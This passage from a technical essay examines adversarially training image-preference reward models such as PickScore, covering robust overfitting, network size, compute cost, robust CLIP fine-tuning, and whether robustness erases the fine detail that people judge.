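The first term uses human comparisons. The second can use any picture, including those from the generator that developers plan to tune. Including those pictures would make the score stable around what the generator produces, at least at the start of tuning, but it would not correct a stable preference for too much saturation.

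Small datasets cause another problem, robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. As adversarial training continues, accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks and then falls. Stopping near the peak works well enough that their network, trained with ordinary PGD, scores 53.4% on RobustBench, slightly above the original TRADES network's 53.1%.

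PickScore's training made only about one pass through its comparisons, which left little opportunity for overfitting. Adversarial training often takes many more passes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) used between 50 and 300, even though its networks started from pretrained weights. Developers who made that many passes through 500,000 comparisons would need to check accuracy on attacked held-out pairs, because overfitting could reduce it without reducing accuracy on unattacked pairs.

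### How large the network must be

One of the papers that Kim and Sim cite, Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), relates a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its data. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, so that it has partly memorized the noise. Under fairly general conditions, its Lipschitz constant $L$, the limit on how fast its output can change, must then be at least about

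$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to memorize $n$ examples, but memorizing them smoothly takes about $nd$.

For 500,000 comparisons and pictures with 150,528 pixel values, $nd$ is about 75 billion, while PickScore and HPSv2 each have about 1 billion parameters. But realistic pictures vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. With 1,000 effective dimensions, $nd$ falls to 500 million, and both models would be large enough. Nobody knows the effective dimension of preference data, so we can't tell from the law whether current reward models are too small.

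The law may not apply to reward models, since it covers only networks that memorize noise. People often disagree about pictures, so a good reward model should not fit every recorded choice, and training for a single pass through the data makes memorization unlikely. The other two papers that Kim and Sim cite prove that a robust classifier must be far more complex than an accurate one for some artificial problems, but they do not establish that this is true for human preferences.

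A network can be too small for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that small digit classifiers trained with PGD could end up giving every picture the same label. But past a certain size, more data can help more than extra parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more data, using the same training compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. Its accuracy under attack was 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. A small network is especially useful as a reward model, because training the generator requires the reward model's gradient at every update.

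### Compute

An ordinary training step passes forward and backward through the network once. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) notes that PGD with $k$ steps needs another $k$ forward and backward passes, which multiplies the cost by about $k+1$. The true factor is somewhat lower, because an attack does not need the gradient with respect to the weights. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, an ordinary training step costs as much as three forward passes, and each attack step costs as much as two. The factor is therefore

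$$\frac{2k+3}{3} = 1+\frac{2k}{3},$$

or 1.7 for one attack step, 3 for three and 7.7 for ten. Their own training, with ten steps, costs nine times as much as ordinary training because TRADES also processes the unaltered pictures.

Fine-tuning a reward model can take so little compute that nine times as much is still a small amount. Fine-tuning PickScore from a pretrained CLIP network took less than an hour on eight A100 processors, so the same number of updates with ten attack steps each would take less than nine hours. Ten times as many updates would take only a few days. For text, Adv-RM tripled the total computing time, but it had to train a new attacking model in every round.

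The cost becomes prohibitive only when the goal is near-perfect robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For ideal synthetic pictures it is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. With 316 million parameters and 100 million pictures, the first term is 0.06 and the second 0.14. Halving both would take 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many pictures, or about 370 times the compute. The remaining 0.48 would stay however much they spent. They estimate that matching people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, about 90%, would take $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their best network used. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is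 Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that extra compute helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

The limit seems to come partly from the attacks themselves. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had misclassified. From their answers, the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. So an attack on a tiny photograph at a radius of 8/255 can sometimes change the correct answer. Preferences may change at a smaller radius, in which case adversarial training would teach the reward model to give the wrong answer.

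AdvXL reduces the compute needed for adversarial training by starting with small images and one-step attacks, then switching briefly to full-size images and three-step attacks. In a test on ImageNet, using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the compute without reducing robustness. Shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels in that stage cut the compute by 75% and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points without an attack and 2.0 under attack. The largest run still took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best network. One-step attacks in an early stage would suit a reward model too, but smaller images might not, because shrinking them removes some of the detail that people judge.

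### Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder

The best evidence against Kim and Sim's statement comes from briefly fine-tuning pretrained networks. FARE, which needs no labels, made the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 much more robust at a radius of 2/255 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 1 point. In text, Tamber and colleagues' robust reward models lost little accuracy on ordinary comparisons. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that text classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters usually performed as well or better on unattacked text after adversarial training.

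ImageNet accuracy can hide larger losses, however. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested FARE on two harder collections as well. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. They also trained a new model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on about a billion web pictures:

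| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | not reported |
| FARE, radius 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 17.4 |
| FARE, radius 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 35.4 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 46.1 | 63.3 | 60.0 |

At a radius of 2/255, FARE lowered accuracy by 1 point on ImageNet but by 30 on ImageNet-A. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the fine-tuning used only ImageNet photographs. ΔCLIP did better on both harder collections, but it is also a larger network, takes larger images and was trained on different data, so adversarial pretraining may not explain all of the difference. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the compute of ordinary CLIP training, which is why earlier researchers chose short fine-tuning.

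These results suggest that developers should fine-tune a reward model's encoder on pictures like the ones it will score. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) similarly argues that training on task-specific data helps a robust encoder keep the information relevant to the task. Developers should test the fine-tuned model on difficult comparisons as well as average ones.

Whether adversarial training works can also depend on the starting model. Wang, Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a model that answers questions about pictures. Training failed completely when they built the model on ordinary CLIP, but made it more robust when they built it on ΔCLIP, a robust encoder. Ganz and Elad adversarially trained ordinary CLIP without such a failure, perhaps because they used a small radius. If adversarial training of a reward model fails, developers could try again from a robust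 encoder before concluding that the method is impractical.

### Why preferences may suffer more than labels

Adversarial training may teach a reward model to ignore the fine details that often decide which picture people prefer. This is an inference that no one appears to have tested on preference data, but the extreme case is easy to prove. Suppose two pictures differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel value, as a lightly sharpened photograph might differ from the original. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$ can make the pictures identical by moving both to their midpoint. Any reward model then gives them equal scores and has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. At a radius of 4/255, this applies to all pairs that differ by up to 8/255 in every pixel value, about 3% of the brightness range.

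Most pictures in preference datasets differ by much more than that, because they come from different generators or different starting noise. The reward model could still learn from their composition and content. But learning from texture with a contrast of a few 255ths would help it little under attack, even if that texture often decided people's choices. A generator trained on the reward model's gradient would then get little guidance about such texture.

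An $L_2$ radius lets an attacker concentrate the change in a small part of the image. Within CLIPAG's small radius, an attacker can change each value in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, such as an eye, by about 11/255, compared with 1/255 if the change is spread evenly over the whole image. A radius that looks tiny on average may therefore be enough to alter the part of a picture that people care about most.

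There is some evidence on each side. In Kawar and colleagues' experiment, the few pictures that looked better with the ordinary guide mostly had better lighting, saturation and focus. But the robust encoders Croce and colleagues tested agreed with people's similarity judgements more often than ordinary encoders did. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a finding that people recognize objects using a narrower range of spatial frequencies, or levels of detail, than networks do. Networks can therefore give up some fine detail without losing anything people use to recognize objects, but people may still notice that detail when they judge which picture looks better.

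Researchers could test this by training the same reward model at several radii, from zero to 4/255, and measuring its accuracy separately on unattacked pairs that differ mainly in content and on unattacked pairs that differ mainly in fine detail. If accuracy fell only on the fine-detail pairs, a smaller radius might preserve the detail while still removing the faintest patterns. Each training run would take hours at PickScore's scale, and most of the expense would probably come from collecting enough human judgements of fine detail.
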